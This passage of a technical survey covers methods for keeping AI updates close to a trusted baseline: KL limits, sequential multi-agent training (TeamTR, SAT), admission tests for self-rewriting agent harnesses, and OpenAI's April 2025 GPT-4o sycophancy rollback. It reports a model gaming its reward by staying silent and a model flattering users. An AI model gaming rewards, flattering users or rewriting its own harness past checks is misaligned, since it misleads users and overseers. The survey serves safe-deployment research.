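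The model learned to say nothing, because silence from the teacher made an empty reply from the student likely, and an empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's conversations better than the trained model's in 84.7% of comparisons with a budget of 10, and in 88.7% with a budget of 20.

A budget of 10 is loose enough to let a model do in every conversation what the reference model does in only one out of 22,000, since ln 22,000 is about 10. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence. The model therefore stayed within 10 of the reference model but moved further than that from the people it imitates.

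Most of the KL divergence came at the start. After a few silent turns, the reference model also predicts more silence, so staying silent adds almost no KL. In longer conversations with the same KL budget, silence was at least as frequent, even though the average KL per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total KL over a whole conversation. The same advice applies to an agent that works through many steps, because a low average per step can hide one decisive change at the beginning.

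Limiting TV instead would be worse. A TV limit of 0.01 allows a model to do anything in 1% of conversations, including things the reference model never does. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit only the actions with the highest expected reward become more likely, even if the reference is a perfect copy of a trusted person. TV is therefore a poor choice for keeping a model near a reference, though it may be a good one for limiting a single update, as in DPPO.

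Their proposed remedy is a more cautious reference model. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any of several plausible explanations of the trusted person's behaviour. When the explanations assign different probabilities, these minimums add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the model asks a person for help. If the true explanation is among them, an action the person would never take has probability zero. Nobody has yet found a practical way to build such a model, so the remedy is untested.

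### Whether a small KL prevents forgetting

A model that learns a new task often gets worse at old ones. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that KL divergence predicts how much worse the model gets. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. For each task they compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, where a model copies example answers. At the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved far more of the old abilities, even without a KL penalty.

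They attribute this to the source of the training data. Reinforcement learning reinforces answers the model already gives, so it tends to find a solution near the original policy, whereas supervised examples can pull the model towards a distant one. Consistent with this, simply training the model to copy its own correct answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO.

The researchers trained a small network to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, then tested how well it still recognised clothing. The KL from the original network to the new one, measured on the digits, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. TV accounted for 80%, and measures of parameter change accounted for at most 58%. When the researchers chose training labels that solved the task with the smallest possible KL, supervised learning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement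 learning. This is the best evidence that forgetting depends on the KL rather than the training method.

The relationship between KL and forgetting is weaker in language models. Shenfeld and colleagues report that KL accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting there. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) tested the same idea across several models, methods and datasets and found a correlation of 0.52, which corresponds to 27%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a curve and the correlation assumes a straight line. *Retaining by Doing* also estimated each KL from 100 examples, and the resulting noise would make any real relationship look weaker. But it includes cases where a larger KL came with less forgetting.

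An operator who retrains an agent can measure KL on the new task without knowing everything the agent could do before. A large value is a good reason to test the old abilities more thoroughly, but the correlation is too modest to justify skipping those tests when the value is small.

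## TeamTR: training the agents of a team one at a time

The trust regions described so far limit changes to a single policy. When several agents share a conversation, changing one also changes what the others read. Suppose a planner writes instructions for a solver. If training makes the planner write shorter instructions, the solver receives instructions unlike any in its own training, and the team's score can fall even though the solver has not changed.

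*TeamTR* deals with this by training the agents one at a time and limiting how far each can change. The team produces new conversations after every update, so the next agent learns from what its teammates write now.

### Why agents should not all update at once

Two updates that each help a team can hurt it when combined. Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Two agents each choose a number, and the team's reward is the product of the two. The first agent's choices average −0.25 and the second's 0.25, so the average reward is −0.06. A KL limit lets each agent move its average by up to 1.

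The second agent usually picks a positive number, so the first should raise its average to 0.75. The first agent usually picks a negative number, so the second should lower its average to −0.75. Either change alone would raise the reward to 0.19, but both together lower it to −0.56. If the second agent waits until the first has changed, it raises its average to 1.25 instead, and the reward rises to 0.94.

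Kuba and colleagues proved that updating in turn works in any task where all the agents share one reward. Their proof splits the advantage of a joint action into one part per agent:

$$A(s,a^1,\dots,a^n)=\sum_{m=1}^{n}A^m(s,a^{1},\dots,a^{m-1},a^m).$$

Each part is the gain from agent m's action, given the actions of the agents before it and the old policies of those after it. Combining this with TRPO's theorem gives

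$$J(\bar\pi)\ge J(\pi)+\sum_{m=1}^{n}\Big[L_m-C\max_s\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^m\,\|\,\bar\pi^m\big)\Big],$$

where L_m is agent m's predicted gain after the earlier agents' updates and C is TRPO's penalty factor. An agent that keeps its old policy contributes zero. If every agent picks the policy with the highest value in the brackets, no term is negative and the team's expected performance cannot fall.

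This guarantee holds for any update order. If the order is random, the team also approaches a state in which no agent can improve the result by changing alone. That state may not be a good one. For example, two agents that exchange files in an old format might do better with a new one, but neither gains by switching first.

In the practical versions, HATRPO replaces the penalty with TRPO's average KL limit, and HAPPO replaces it with PPO's clipping. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later showed that both fit a more general framework, which gives their actual objectives some theoretical support. In three StarCraft II battles, these methods and an older one all reached a 100% win rate, so the results did not show which was better. On simulated robots with a separate agent for each body part, both did better than three older methods, and HATRPO's lead grew with the number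 of agents.

### From simultaneous actions to conversations

HATRPO and HAPPO collect one batch of runs and reuse it for every agent. When the second agent updates, they reweight each recorded advantage by how much more or less likely the first agent's action has become. This works when both agents act at the same moment.

In a conversation, the first agent's message becomes part of the second agent's situation. The reweighting does not account for this effect because it does not adjust for how often situations arise.

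Operators could reweight whole conversations by multiplying the probability ratios of every message from an updated agent, but the resulting weights vary enormously. In a test with five agents, *TeamTR* found that 100 old runs were worth about as much as 41 fresh ones for the second agent's update, but only 4 for the fifth's. The largest weight on a single run was 4,582.

*MARFT* (Liao, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes other differences. Agents built on language models respond at different times, follow role descriptions and may run on different kinds of model. Liao and colleagues warn that applying unadapted single-model training methods to such teams often makes training unstable or leaves some agents inactive.

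### How TeamTR trains a team

TeamTR's training proceeds in stages, and each agent gets one update per stage. An update has four steps.

1. The current team, including any agents already updated in this stage, attempts each of a batch of prompts several times.
2. TeamTR calculates the advantage of each attempt as GRPO does, then divides it by the standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt.
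3. One agent trains on its own messages with PPO's clipped objective and a KL penalty. The penalty's strength adjusts to keep the agent within its KL limit.
4. The updated agent rejoins the team before the next agent's turn.

The KL limit applies to whole messages. The KL between two distributions over messages is the sum of the differences at each token, averaged over messages from the old agent:

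$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[\sum_{u}\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(x_u\mid s,x_{<u})}{\pi_{\text{new}}(x_u\mid s,x_{<u})}\Big]\le\delta.$$

Here s is the conversation so far and x_u is token u of the message. The experiments use δ = 0.01, which allows an average of only 0.00001 per token in a 1,000-token message.

The theorems assume that exactly one agent speaks at a time and that the router stays fixed. They do not cover agents that write simultaneously, make overlapping tool calls or work on separate branches of a shared document.

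### Why old runs cost more in a larger team

When an agent changes, the team's state distribution shifts, and the surrogate objective ignores this shift. *TeamTR* proves that for one update within the limit, the resulting error is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\delta},$$

where A_max is the largest possible advantage. Call this amount one unit.

With fresh runs, each update costs one unit, so eight agents cost 8 units. Now suppose the operators collect runs only at the start of the stage. The first update still costs one unit. The second costs two, one for the shift it causes itself and one because the first update has already made the runs out of date. The eighth costs eight. For n agents the total is

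$$1+2+\dots+n=\frac{n(n+1)}{2},$$

which is 36 units for a team of eight. Doubling the team to 16 raises the total to 136 units with old runs but only 16 with fresh ones.

These figures are upper limits on the error, and another proof gives a much lower limit for old runs. Because only one agent speaks at a time, the whole team acts as a single policy, and a stage is one large update to that policy. If operators measure every agent's KL on the old runs, the team's average KL is at most 8δ. Achiam's bound for a limit on average KL then gives a maximum error of √8, or about 2.8 units. The theory therefore does not establish that old runs are more dangerous, and the case for fresh runs depends on experiments.

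### A lower bound that cannot promise improvement

*TeamTR* presents its theorem as a lower bound on improvement, equal to the predicted gain minus the penalties. An update guarantees progress only if this bound is above zero. But an update within the limit can have a predicted gain of at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,A_{\max}}{1-\gamma},$$

and one unit of penalty is γ/(1 − γ) times this amount. With γ = 0.9, the penalty at the limit is nine times the largest possible gain. The bound can be positive only if γ is below 0.5, which would mean that each turn of delay more than halves the value of a reward.

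Choosing a smaller δ does not help, because the gain and the penalty both shrink with the square root of δ. TRPO's penalty shrinks with the KL itself, so a small enough step can guarantee a gain. TeamTR's bound limits the possible loss, but it does not establish monotonic improvement for realistic values of γ.

The experimenters also computed a version of the bound from their training records. On the mathematics test AIME 2025, it rose along with measured performance and usually stayed below it. They advise treating the computed bound as a diagnostic, because two of its inputs are estimates. The first is the error in the estimated advantages. The true advantages can't be observed, so the experimenters used a stand-in for this error, which made up 18% of the total penalty on average. The second is the KL, which they estimated from sampled tokens. In 2.4% of cases where the KL was close to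 the limit, using only half of those tokens changed whether the update counted as within the limit.

### Results in teams of two to eight

The main comparison is with naive sequential training, which reuses the runs from the start of each stage. The experimenters trained teams of identical 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 models with the same total number of runs per stage. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, averaged over three random seeds.

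| Agents | Penalty units, old runs | Penalty units, fresh runs | Accuracy, old runs | Accuracy, TeamTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 82.1% | 83.5% |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | 75.8% | 86.1% |
| 6 | 21 | 6 | 66.3% | 87.2% |
| 8 | 36 | 8 | 58.7% | 87.9% |

The difference between TeamTR and naive training is small with two agents but 29 points with eight, far more than chance would produce. Under naive training, each additional agent made the team worse, while TeamTR gained 4.4 points as the team grew from two agents to eight.

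The experimenters also measured how much the surrogate objective changed when they computed it from old runs instead of fresh ones. They report that this change grew as team size to the power 1.94 under naive training and 1.07 under TeamTR. Fitting a power law to their published averages gives exponents of about 2.3 and 1.2, an equally clear contrast.

The theorem does not explain this contrast, because the gap depends on how far the team has drifted since the start of the stage, and equal KL limits allow the same drift under both methods. The naively trained agents must have changed more per update, or in ways that reinforced each other. *TeamTR* does report that, in another experiment, its sequential baselines broke the KL limit much more often.

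A second set of experiments removed or altered parts of the method, using three 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on AIME 2024.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full TeamTR (δ = 0.01) | 88.1% |
| Adaptive KL penalty without a firm limit | 84.9% |
| Tighter limit (δ = 0.001) | 82.5% |
| Fresh runs after every second update | 79.3% |
| Looser limit (δ = 0.1) | 75.1% |
| Old runs with reweighting | 74.5% |
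| Old runs | 71.1% |
| Fresh runs without a trust region | 68.3% |

Both parts of the method matter. Fresh runs without a trust region did no better than old runs with a trust region. Changing the order of the updates moved accuracy by about one point, which fits the theorem, since it is meant to hold for any order. The test has only 30 problems, so the exact differences might not carry over to other problems. The largest differences, though, are well outside the variation between seeds.

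The problem persisted with stronger models. A team of models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters scored 77.8% with naive training and 92.5% with TeamTR. On τ-bench, where agents use tools that change the state of a simulated service, the average success rate on a single attempt rose from 45.6% to 52.9%.

TeamTR used 11.1% more tokens than naive training and took 12% longer per update. It collects runs three times per stage instead of once, so with such a small overhead, each update probably learns from a smaller batch.

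### Replacing a member of the team

The direct swap that lowered a team's AIME 2024 score by 18 points replaced the smallest of three Qwen2.5 models with a larger Qwen3 model after 20 stages of training. After another 20 stages, the team had reached only 58.2%.

Much of the trouble came from mismatched formats. The older models could receive a default system prompt that the new one lacked, the new model could write its reasoning between special tags, and the models formatted tool calls differently. The experimenters fixed these problems one at a time and then aligned the new model with the old one.

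| Changes made before the swap | Immediate drop, in points | Accuracy 20 stages later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3 | 58.2% |
| Same system prompt for all agents | 12.1 | 67.5% |
| Also no reasoning tags | 8.7 | 73.1% |
| Also a common format for tool calls | 6.2 | 76.8% |
| Also alignment on 500 contexts | 2.9 | 85.3% |

The format changes, which an operator could make without any training, account for 12.1 of the 15.4 points by which the drop shrank. Alignment accounts for the other 3.3 points and had a larger effect later, adding 8.5 points to the final accuracy.

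To align the new model with the old agent, the experimenters collected 500 points in conversations where the old agent was about to speak. They trained the new model to imitate the old agent's messages at those points until its KL divergence from the old agent was within the usual limit. A larger model therefore starts by copying the smaller one it replaces, then improves through ordinary updates. Both models must divide text into the same tokens, because otherwise their token probabilities can't be compared directly.

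*TeamTR* states that its theorem's bound applies only to the updates after a swap, and that the swap itself may lower performance. Accuracy can fall even when the alignment succeeds. A KL divergence of 0.01 permits a total variation (TV) distance of up to 0.07, so if the agent sends one message per problem, accuracy could fall by up to 7 points. The observed drop of 2.9 points is within that range.

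The alignment limit also applies only to the sampled contexts. A type of situation that arises once in 1,000 turns has a 61% chance of not appearing in 500 independent samples. A newcomer could imitate its predecessor closely on all 500 and still delete the wrong files when that situation arises.

A limit on updates therefore does not make a new agent safe to admit. Operators still need to test the team with the new agent and keep a saved copy of the whole previous team as a fallback. The other agents start adapting to the new agent as soon as training resumes, so restoring only the old agent would create another untested team.

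An agent that joins without replacing anyone has no predecessor to imitate. The nearest equivalent would be a silent agent, which is also what MonoScale's ban produces.

### SAT: reusing runs and blending models

Two of TeamTR's designers also worked on *SAT* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a related method for the AAMAS 2026 conference. SAT trains a team that has no coordinator to assign work or judge the agents' answers. Like TeamTR, it updates agents in turn, but its theory allows several to act at once.

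SAT collects runs only at the start of each stage. For later agents, it reweights those runs by the probability ratios of the updated agents' actions and caps each weight at 1. The cap prevents very large weights but introduces a bias. The theorem subtracts this bias as a separate term, so operators would need to know its size to calculate the guarantee. In TeamTR's experiments, a form of reweighting recovered only 3.4 of the 17 points lost by using old runs, although that test did not use SAT's exact rule.

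SAT applies its KL limit to every situation rather than to the average across situations. In practice, it checks that all but a small share of sampled situations meet the limit, so rare ones can still exceed it. Its theorem has the same weakness as TeamTR's. Xie and colleagues prove separately that one update can gain at most √(2δ) A_max/(1 − γ), and the theorem's penalty at the limit is again γ/(1 − γ) times that bound.

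To admit a replacement, SAT blends the old and new models:

$$\pi_{\text{start}}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)^{\frac{1}{1+\lambda}}\;\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)^{\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}}.$$

When λ is zero, the newcomer acts freely. A larger λ makes it act more like its predecessor, and SAT uses the smallest λ that satisfies the limit in each situation. If the limit held in every situation, it would also cover the replacement step, which TeamTR's alignment on sampled contexts does not cover.

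The replacement tests began with three 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models that averaged 56.5% over two mathematics tests and one test of asking useful questions. Replacing two of them with 8-billion-parameter versions raised the average by 10.4 points, about the same as training the larger team from scratch. Replacing one with an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model lowered the average by 0.6 points. That drop could be chance, but the extra size clearly did not bring a large gain. In the first stage after a replacement, monotonic improvement failed in 2.5% to 4.7% of cases.

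*SAT* claims in its abstract that three 4-billion-parameter agents beat the much larger Qwen3-32B, but its figures conflict. One results table lists the small team at 86.3% on AIME 2024, while the text lists it at 70.3% and attributes the 86.3% to a team of 8-billion-parameter models. The starting average of 56.5% in the replacement tests matches the lower figure. If that figure is right, the small team did worse than Qwen3-32B, which scored 81.4%.

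## Self-modifying agents: adopting a change only if it passes two tests

An agent can change a great deal while its language model stays the same. Some agents now rewrite their harness (the prompts, tools, memory and code around the model) after they fail at a task. A rewrite that fixes those failures can also make the agent fail at tasks it used to complete. For example, telling a coding agent to produce its output file early may help on tasks where it tends to run out of time, but hurt on tasks that need careful planning first.

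The baseline here is the current harness, and the fallback is to keep it. The hard part is deciding how much evidence to require before replacing it with a new one.

### How three systems check their changes

*MOSS* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that rewrites the source code of OpenClaw, an agent that people use through chat services such as Slack and Discord. MOSS collects conversations that went badly, has a coding agent write a fix, and replays the same requests with the new version. It then asks the user for permission to install the new version, and restores the old one if a health check fails. In one cycle, the average score on four tasks rose from 0.25 to 0.61.

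The replay covers only the failures that prompted the change, so it cannot reveal damage elsewhere. A health check can catch a program that won't start, but probably not one that gives worse answers. The replay also favours the new version. MOSS scores the old version on the original conversations, which it selected because they went badly, but gives the new version a fresh attempt. If an agent succeeds at a task half the time, half of its failures would succeed on a rerun even if nothing had changed.

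*HarnessX* (2026) describes a stricter check, which rejects any edit that breaks a task the agent had already solved. A task counts as solved if the agent succeeds in at least one of two attempts. Scores rose by an average of 14.5 points across 15 combinations of model and benchmark. This average uses the best score from any round, measured on the same tasks that HarnessX used to develop its edits.

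The check did not prevent a steady decline. With GPT-5.4 on 103 GAIA questions, the score began at 73.8%, never rose above that, and ended at 49.5% after 15 rounds. *HarnessX* attributes this to many small losses that the check missed. If the success rate per attempt on a task falls from 90% to 60%, the chance of at least one success in two attempts falls only from 99% to 84%, so the check will usually miss the decline.

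A rule this strict can also reject harmless edits. Suppose the agent has solved 76 questions and has a 99% chance of solving each one again. The chance that it solves all 76 again is 47%, so an edit with no effect would fail more than half the time.

HarnessX did better when it kept several harnesses and sent each question to the one with the best record on similar questions. An edit to one harness could then affect only the questions sent to it, and the final score was 87.4%.

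In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide the tasks into two sets and show the agent its failures from only one. They accept an edit to the harness if the number of successes rises on at least one set and falls on neither. They tested three models on three benchmarks, with 64 to 180 tasks each and two attempts per task. All nine final harnesses scored higher on both sets.

The largest gain, from 44.4% to 85.0%, is far too big to be luck, but the smallest gain on a hidden set was one extra success in 66 attempts. The rule largely explains the lack of declines, because it accepts only edits that lower neither score. An edit with no effect would pass roughly a quarter to a third of the time, since luck is about as likely to raise each score as to lower it.

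*Code as Agent Harness* (2026) recommends more caution. It compares a harness edit to a change in safety-critical software and calls for regression tests on unseen tasks, a trial release and a way to roll back.

### The two-test rule

Several of MOSS's designers later worked out how large a gain on failed tasks has to be to outweigh possible losses elsewhere. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, start from the current agent's failure rate Z. They call the change's contribution to the overall score through failed tasks L. D is the average size of the change in expected score on previously successful tasks, counting gains and losses alike. Then

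$$J(\text{new})-J(\text{old})\ \ge\ L-(1-Z)\,D.$$

The overall change is the sum of the changes on the two groups. In the worst case, every change on previously successful tasks is a loss.

Suppose the agent fails 400 of 1,000 tasks and the operators cap D at 0.05. The change could then break up to 30 of the 600 successful tasks, so it must repair more than 30 of the 400 failed ones. In the formula, L must exceed 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03, before any allowance for measurement error.

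An agent may fail at a task on one run and succeed on the next. Cai and colleagues therefore split such tasks between the groups, so a task with a 30% failure rate counts 30% towards the failed group and 70% towards the successful one. They also rerun both agents on the test tasks, which avoids the bias in MOSS's replay.

Their rule, called Two-Gate, adopts a change only if the estimates meet three conditions:

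$$\hat L\ge\tau,\qquad \hat D\le\delta,\qquad \Delta=\tau-\varepsilon_L-(1-\hat Z+\varepsilon_Z)(\delta+\varepsilon_D)>0.$$

Hats mark estimates, and each ε is the largest likely error in one of them. The operators choose τ, the smallest acceptable gain, and δ, the largest acceptable change. The third condition ensures that the gain outweighs both the permitted losses and the errors. If any condition fails, the current agent stays, much as SPIBB keeps the baseline's behaviour where it has too few records.

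The main theorem limits the probability of adopting a change whose true gain is below Δ. Over many rounds, the guaranteed gains add up, and the total risk is at most the sum of the individual rounds' risks. This holds even though each round depends on the previous ones.

The allowance for error can be large. Cai and colleagues illustrate their formulas with 1,000 failed tasks, 2,000 reference tasks and 20,000 runs of each agent per task. For a 40% failure rate and δ = 0.05, those settings raise the required gain from 0.03 to about 0.23, so the change would have to repair 58% of failures. The evaluation would take about 88 million runs, and the risk of a wrong adoption could still be as high as 12%.

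Operators who care only about the average score could compare the two averages directly, which needs far less data. The second test is useful for operators who also want to limit disruption. A change that repairs 200 tasks and breaks 150 raises the average, but users who relied on those 150 tasks may not accept it.

### Limiting results instead of probabilities

The limit on D resembles a trust region, but it restricts changes in results rather than in action probabilities. Suppose an agent that always wrote "1/2" starts writing "0.5". If the grader accepts both, D is zero, even though the KL divergence from the new behaviour to the old is infinite because the old agent never wrote "0.5".

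Cai and colleagues prove that a KL limit of 2δ² gives the same guarantee as a limit of δ on D. For δ = 0.05, that is a KL limit of 0.005. Every change within the KL limit also meets the limit on D, but many useful changes meet only the limit on D. A new tool, for example, usually leads to actions that the old agent could not take.

Checking D requires only scores, so it works with models whose providers do not reveal token probabilities. Operators do need a reliable way to score every test task, whereas they can measure KL on ungraded text. The limit also does not restrict behaviour that the score leaves out. If only answers are scored, an agent that still gets them right but now deletes the user's temporary files has a D of zero.

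Measuring D takes many runs per task, because random variation between runs raises the measured value even when behaviour hasn't changed. If operators ran an agent and an identical copy three times each on tasks that the agent solves 90% of the time, the measured D would average 0.15. On tasks it solves 50% of the time, the average would be 0.31. Cai and colleagues show that with m runs per task this bias is at most 1/√(2m), so 200 runs are enough to keep it below 0.05.

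### A ceiling that comes from the test

Two-Gate stops accepting changes once the agent's score is high enough, even if better versions exist. If 4% of tasks fail and δ is 0.05, a change must raise the score by more than 0.96 × 0.05 = 0.048. Repairing every failure without breaking anything would add only 0.04, so Two-Gate would reject that change.

In general, the rule can accept a change only while the current score satisfies

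$$J<1-(1-Z)\,\delta-\varepsilon,$$

where ε combines several measurement errors. If every task is simply right or wrong, δ = 0.05 and there is no measurement error, progress stops at a failure rate of about 4.8%. With the errors from the 88-million-run example, it stops at about 22%.

The reason is that Two-Gate treats the full permitted change as a possible loss, even when a candidate has done no measurable harm. A second rule, Measured-margin, subtracts the losses it actually observes:

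$$\hat M=\hat L-\varepsilon_L-(1-\hat Z+\varepsilon_Z)(\hat D^{-}+\varepsilon_D^{-})>0.$$

D⁻ is the average loss on previously successful tasks, so improvements no longer count against the candidate. The operators still set a maximum for D⁻. In the 4% example, a change that repairs half the failures and breaks nothing has a margin of 0.02 before allowing for measurement error, so this rule can accept it if the measurements are precise enough. With the same data and limits, the rule accepts every change that Two-Gate accepts and has the same kind of guarantee.

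Any rule for adopting changes needs more test runs as an agent approaches a perfect score, because the remaining gains shrink and become harder to tell apart from losses. Cai and colleagues prove that halving the distance to a perfect score at least doubles the minimum number of runs in the worst case. The testing plan they show to be sufficient needs about 16 times as many runs for each halving, so the true increase may lie anywhere between the two.

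### New test data and changing tasks

After adopting a change, the operators need new test data for two reasons. The old labels record which tasks the previous agent failed, and the new agent may fail on different ones. The operators also used the old data to select the new agent, so its score on that data is partly luck.

Lucky passes accumulate when operators keep testing on the same tasks. Suppose an agent proposes 20 changes that make no difference, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. If the operators reuse the tasks, they compare each new change with an agent that already includes the earlier lucky ones. The score on those tasks can keep rising while performance on other tasks stays flat or falls.

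Hiding the tasks from the agent does not fully solve this. Self-Harness never shows the agent its hidden set, but it uses that set in every round to decide which edits to keep. The admission rule in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) requires fresh, independent data for validation.

Users' tasks may also change. If the task distribution moves by a total variation (TV) distance of 0.02 between two rounds, the average score can fall by up to 2 points even if the agent doesn't change. Cai and colleagues therefore subtract the sum of these distances from the guaranteed gain. If ten adoptions each guarantee 1 point and the tasks shift by 0.02 each time, the guaranteed gain is 10 points but the possible loss is 20. The theorem then no longer guarantees that the agent has improved, although it may have.

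As with MonoScale, the new agent can change what users ask. The guarantee can include this effect only if the operators know its maximum size before they release the agent, and they rarely know this.

A change that passes both tests can still leave the agent unable to improve further, because the harness also controls how the agent writes its next modification. Cai and colleagues construct two cases with the same successful first update. In one, the agent later finds another improvement, and in the other it never does. Tests on users' tasks could not have distinguished the two cases, which is a reason to keep earlier versions even after a successful change.

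### How many good changes a cautious test rejects

Cai and colleagues ran an experiment on DS-1000, a set of 1,000 data-science coding problems. GPT-5.4 mini wrote modifications to the harness it used to solve them. It produced 96 modifications in each of three ways: independently, after seeing its own attempts, and after also learning which attempts were correct.

The experiment used four groups of problems. In each group, the model used 8 problems to write its modifications, and the validation test used another 48. An audit made three fresh runs of every version on each of a further 56 problems. A modification met the target if it added at least 0.05 through previously failed tasks and changed previously successful ones by at most 0.50.

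| How the model wrote the modification | Met the target in the audit | Passed validation |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 37 of 96 | 2 of 96 |
| After seeing its attempts | 25 of 96 | 0 of 96 |
| After also seeing which were correct | 33 of 96 | 0 of 96 |

The validation test therefore rejected 93 of the 95 modifications that looked good in the audit. Some of those 93 probably looked good by luck, since the audit estimates are noisy too. The experimenters reran three rejected candidates with strong audit records and confirmed that one met the target.

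That candidate raised the number of successful runs from 56 to 89 out of 168, an increase of about 20 percentage points. In validation, it had repaired 7 of 48 problems, a gain of 0.146. But with so few problems, the lower confidence limit on the gain was 0.038, below the required 0.05, so the current agent stayed in place. Part of the candidate's advantage may have come from extra computing, because modifications could call the model more often.

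The experiment shows the downside of caution, but it does not test the guarantee of improvement, because it used a simpler validation rule than Two-Gate and its target is too loose for the theorem to apply. About 30% of the problems in the confirmed candidate's audit group had previously been solved. A permitted change of 0.50 on those problems could lower the group's overall success rate by 0.15, three times the required gain.

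### How many tasks it takes to judge a newcomer

The same arithmetic applies to any new agent, whether it rewrote itself or joined from outside. Suppose the current team succeeds on 60% of tasks and the new version on 55%. If the operators test each version on its own random sample of n tasks, they need about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[0.60\times0.40+0.55\times0.45\big]}{(0.60-0.55)^2}\approx 1{,}530$$

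tasks per version. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% when the versions are equally good. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means that it detects a decline of this size four times out of five.

| True success rate of the new version | Tasks per version |
|---|---|
| 50% | 385 |
| 55% | 1,530 |
| 58% | 9,490 |
| 59% | 37,800 |

With 50 tasks per version, about as many as MonoScale generates for each new agent, the chance of detecting the five-point decline is about 8%. With 165, the number of GAIA questions in the MonoScale experiments, it is 15%. An operator who finds no significant decline in such a small test has learned very little. It is safer to keep the current version until there is evidence that the new one is better, as Two-Gate does.

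Testing many versions requires more tasks. To keep the total risk of a false alarm at 5% over 20 comparisons, the operators can allow a 0.25% risk for each. Detecting the five-point decline then requires about 2,910 tasks per version, preferably new ones for each comparison.

Running both versions on the same tasks reduces these numbers. Some tasks are easy for both and some are too hard for both, so comparing task by task removes much of the variation. For m pairs of runs on a task, the variance of the measured difference is

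$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{old}}^2+\sigma_{\text{new}}^2-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\text{old},\text{new})}{m},$$

which shrinks as the two versions' results become more alike. Cai and colleagues suggest giving both runs in a pair the same external conditions, such as identical replies from outside services.

The number of tasks needed then depends on how often the two versions get different results. The table shows how many tasks a paired test needs to detect the fall from 60% to 55%, again with 80% power.

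| Only the old version succeeds | Only the new version succeeds | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 22% | 1,540 |
| 15% | 10% | 780 |
| 10% | 5% | 470 |

The top row shows the case where the two versions' results are unrelated, so pairing doesn't help. A small edit to a harness is more likely to resemble the bottom row, which needs less than a third as many tasks.

Random variation limits the saving. If the same agent gets different results on 20% of tasks when it runs twice, a slightly modified agent will probably differ from it on about as many. Averaging several runs per task helps but requires more runs. Pairing also doesn't remove the bias from reusing tasks, because a version selected on a set of tasks has an unfair advantage on them.

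## The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025: withdrawing a deployed update

MonoScale and Two-Gate test a change before release, but a change can pass its tests and still prove harmful afterwards. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Within days, the company restored an earlier version for all users.

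OpenAI published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April, which attributes the fault to an emphasis on short-term feedback. On 2 May it published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which gives details of the training, the tests and the withdrawal.

### What the update changed in training

For each GPT-4o update, OpenAI's engineers tested many small training changes separately and then combined them in one model. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One of these changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

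Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new signal, based on users' ratings, probably made the shift larger, because those ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI has no evidence that it does so broadly.

Testing changes separately can miss a problem that appears only when they are combined. Suppose an honest answer earns a reward 0.20 higher than a flattering one. One change cuts that lead by 0.12 and another cuts it by 0.10. Either change alone leaves the honest answer ahead, but together they put the flattering answer ahead by 0.02, so training favours flattery.

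Neither account mentions a limit on how far the update could move the model from the previous version. Such a limit might have reduced the shift but not necessarily prevented it. For example, the Mixtral teacher described earlier learned to stay silent even within a strict KL budget.

### Why the tests approved it

OpenAI tested the combined model offline on fixed sets of prompts, and the results were generally good. It also ran an A/B test in which a small number of users received the new version, and their ratings and usage suggested that they liked it.

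Some expert testers who talked to the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. No release test measured sycophancy either. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that research part of the release process.

The update had scored well, but a few experts were uneasy about it. OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

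OpenAI trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then judged it in an A/B test partly by the same kind of ratings. If users reward flattery, a flattering model does well in both training and the test. A larger test would only have measured users' approval more precisely, and an automatic rollback triggered by falling ratings would probably have left the update in place.

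Short trials can also miss delayed effects. A user may enjoy a compliment today and, a month later, regret the advice that came with it. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

### From release to rollback

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
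| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Monitored usage, internal signals and user feedback, and by Sunday recognised the fault |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | Changed the system prompt to reduce the harm |
| Monday 28 April | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, although OpenAI does not say how many of them used the faulty version.

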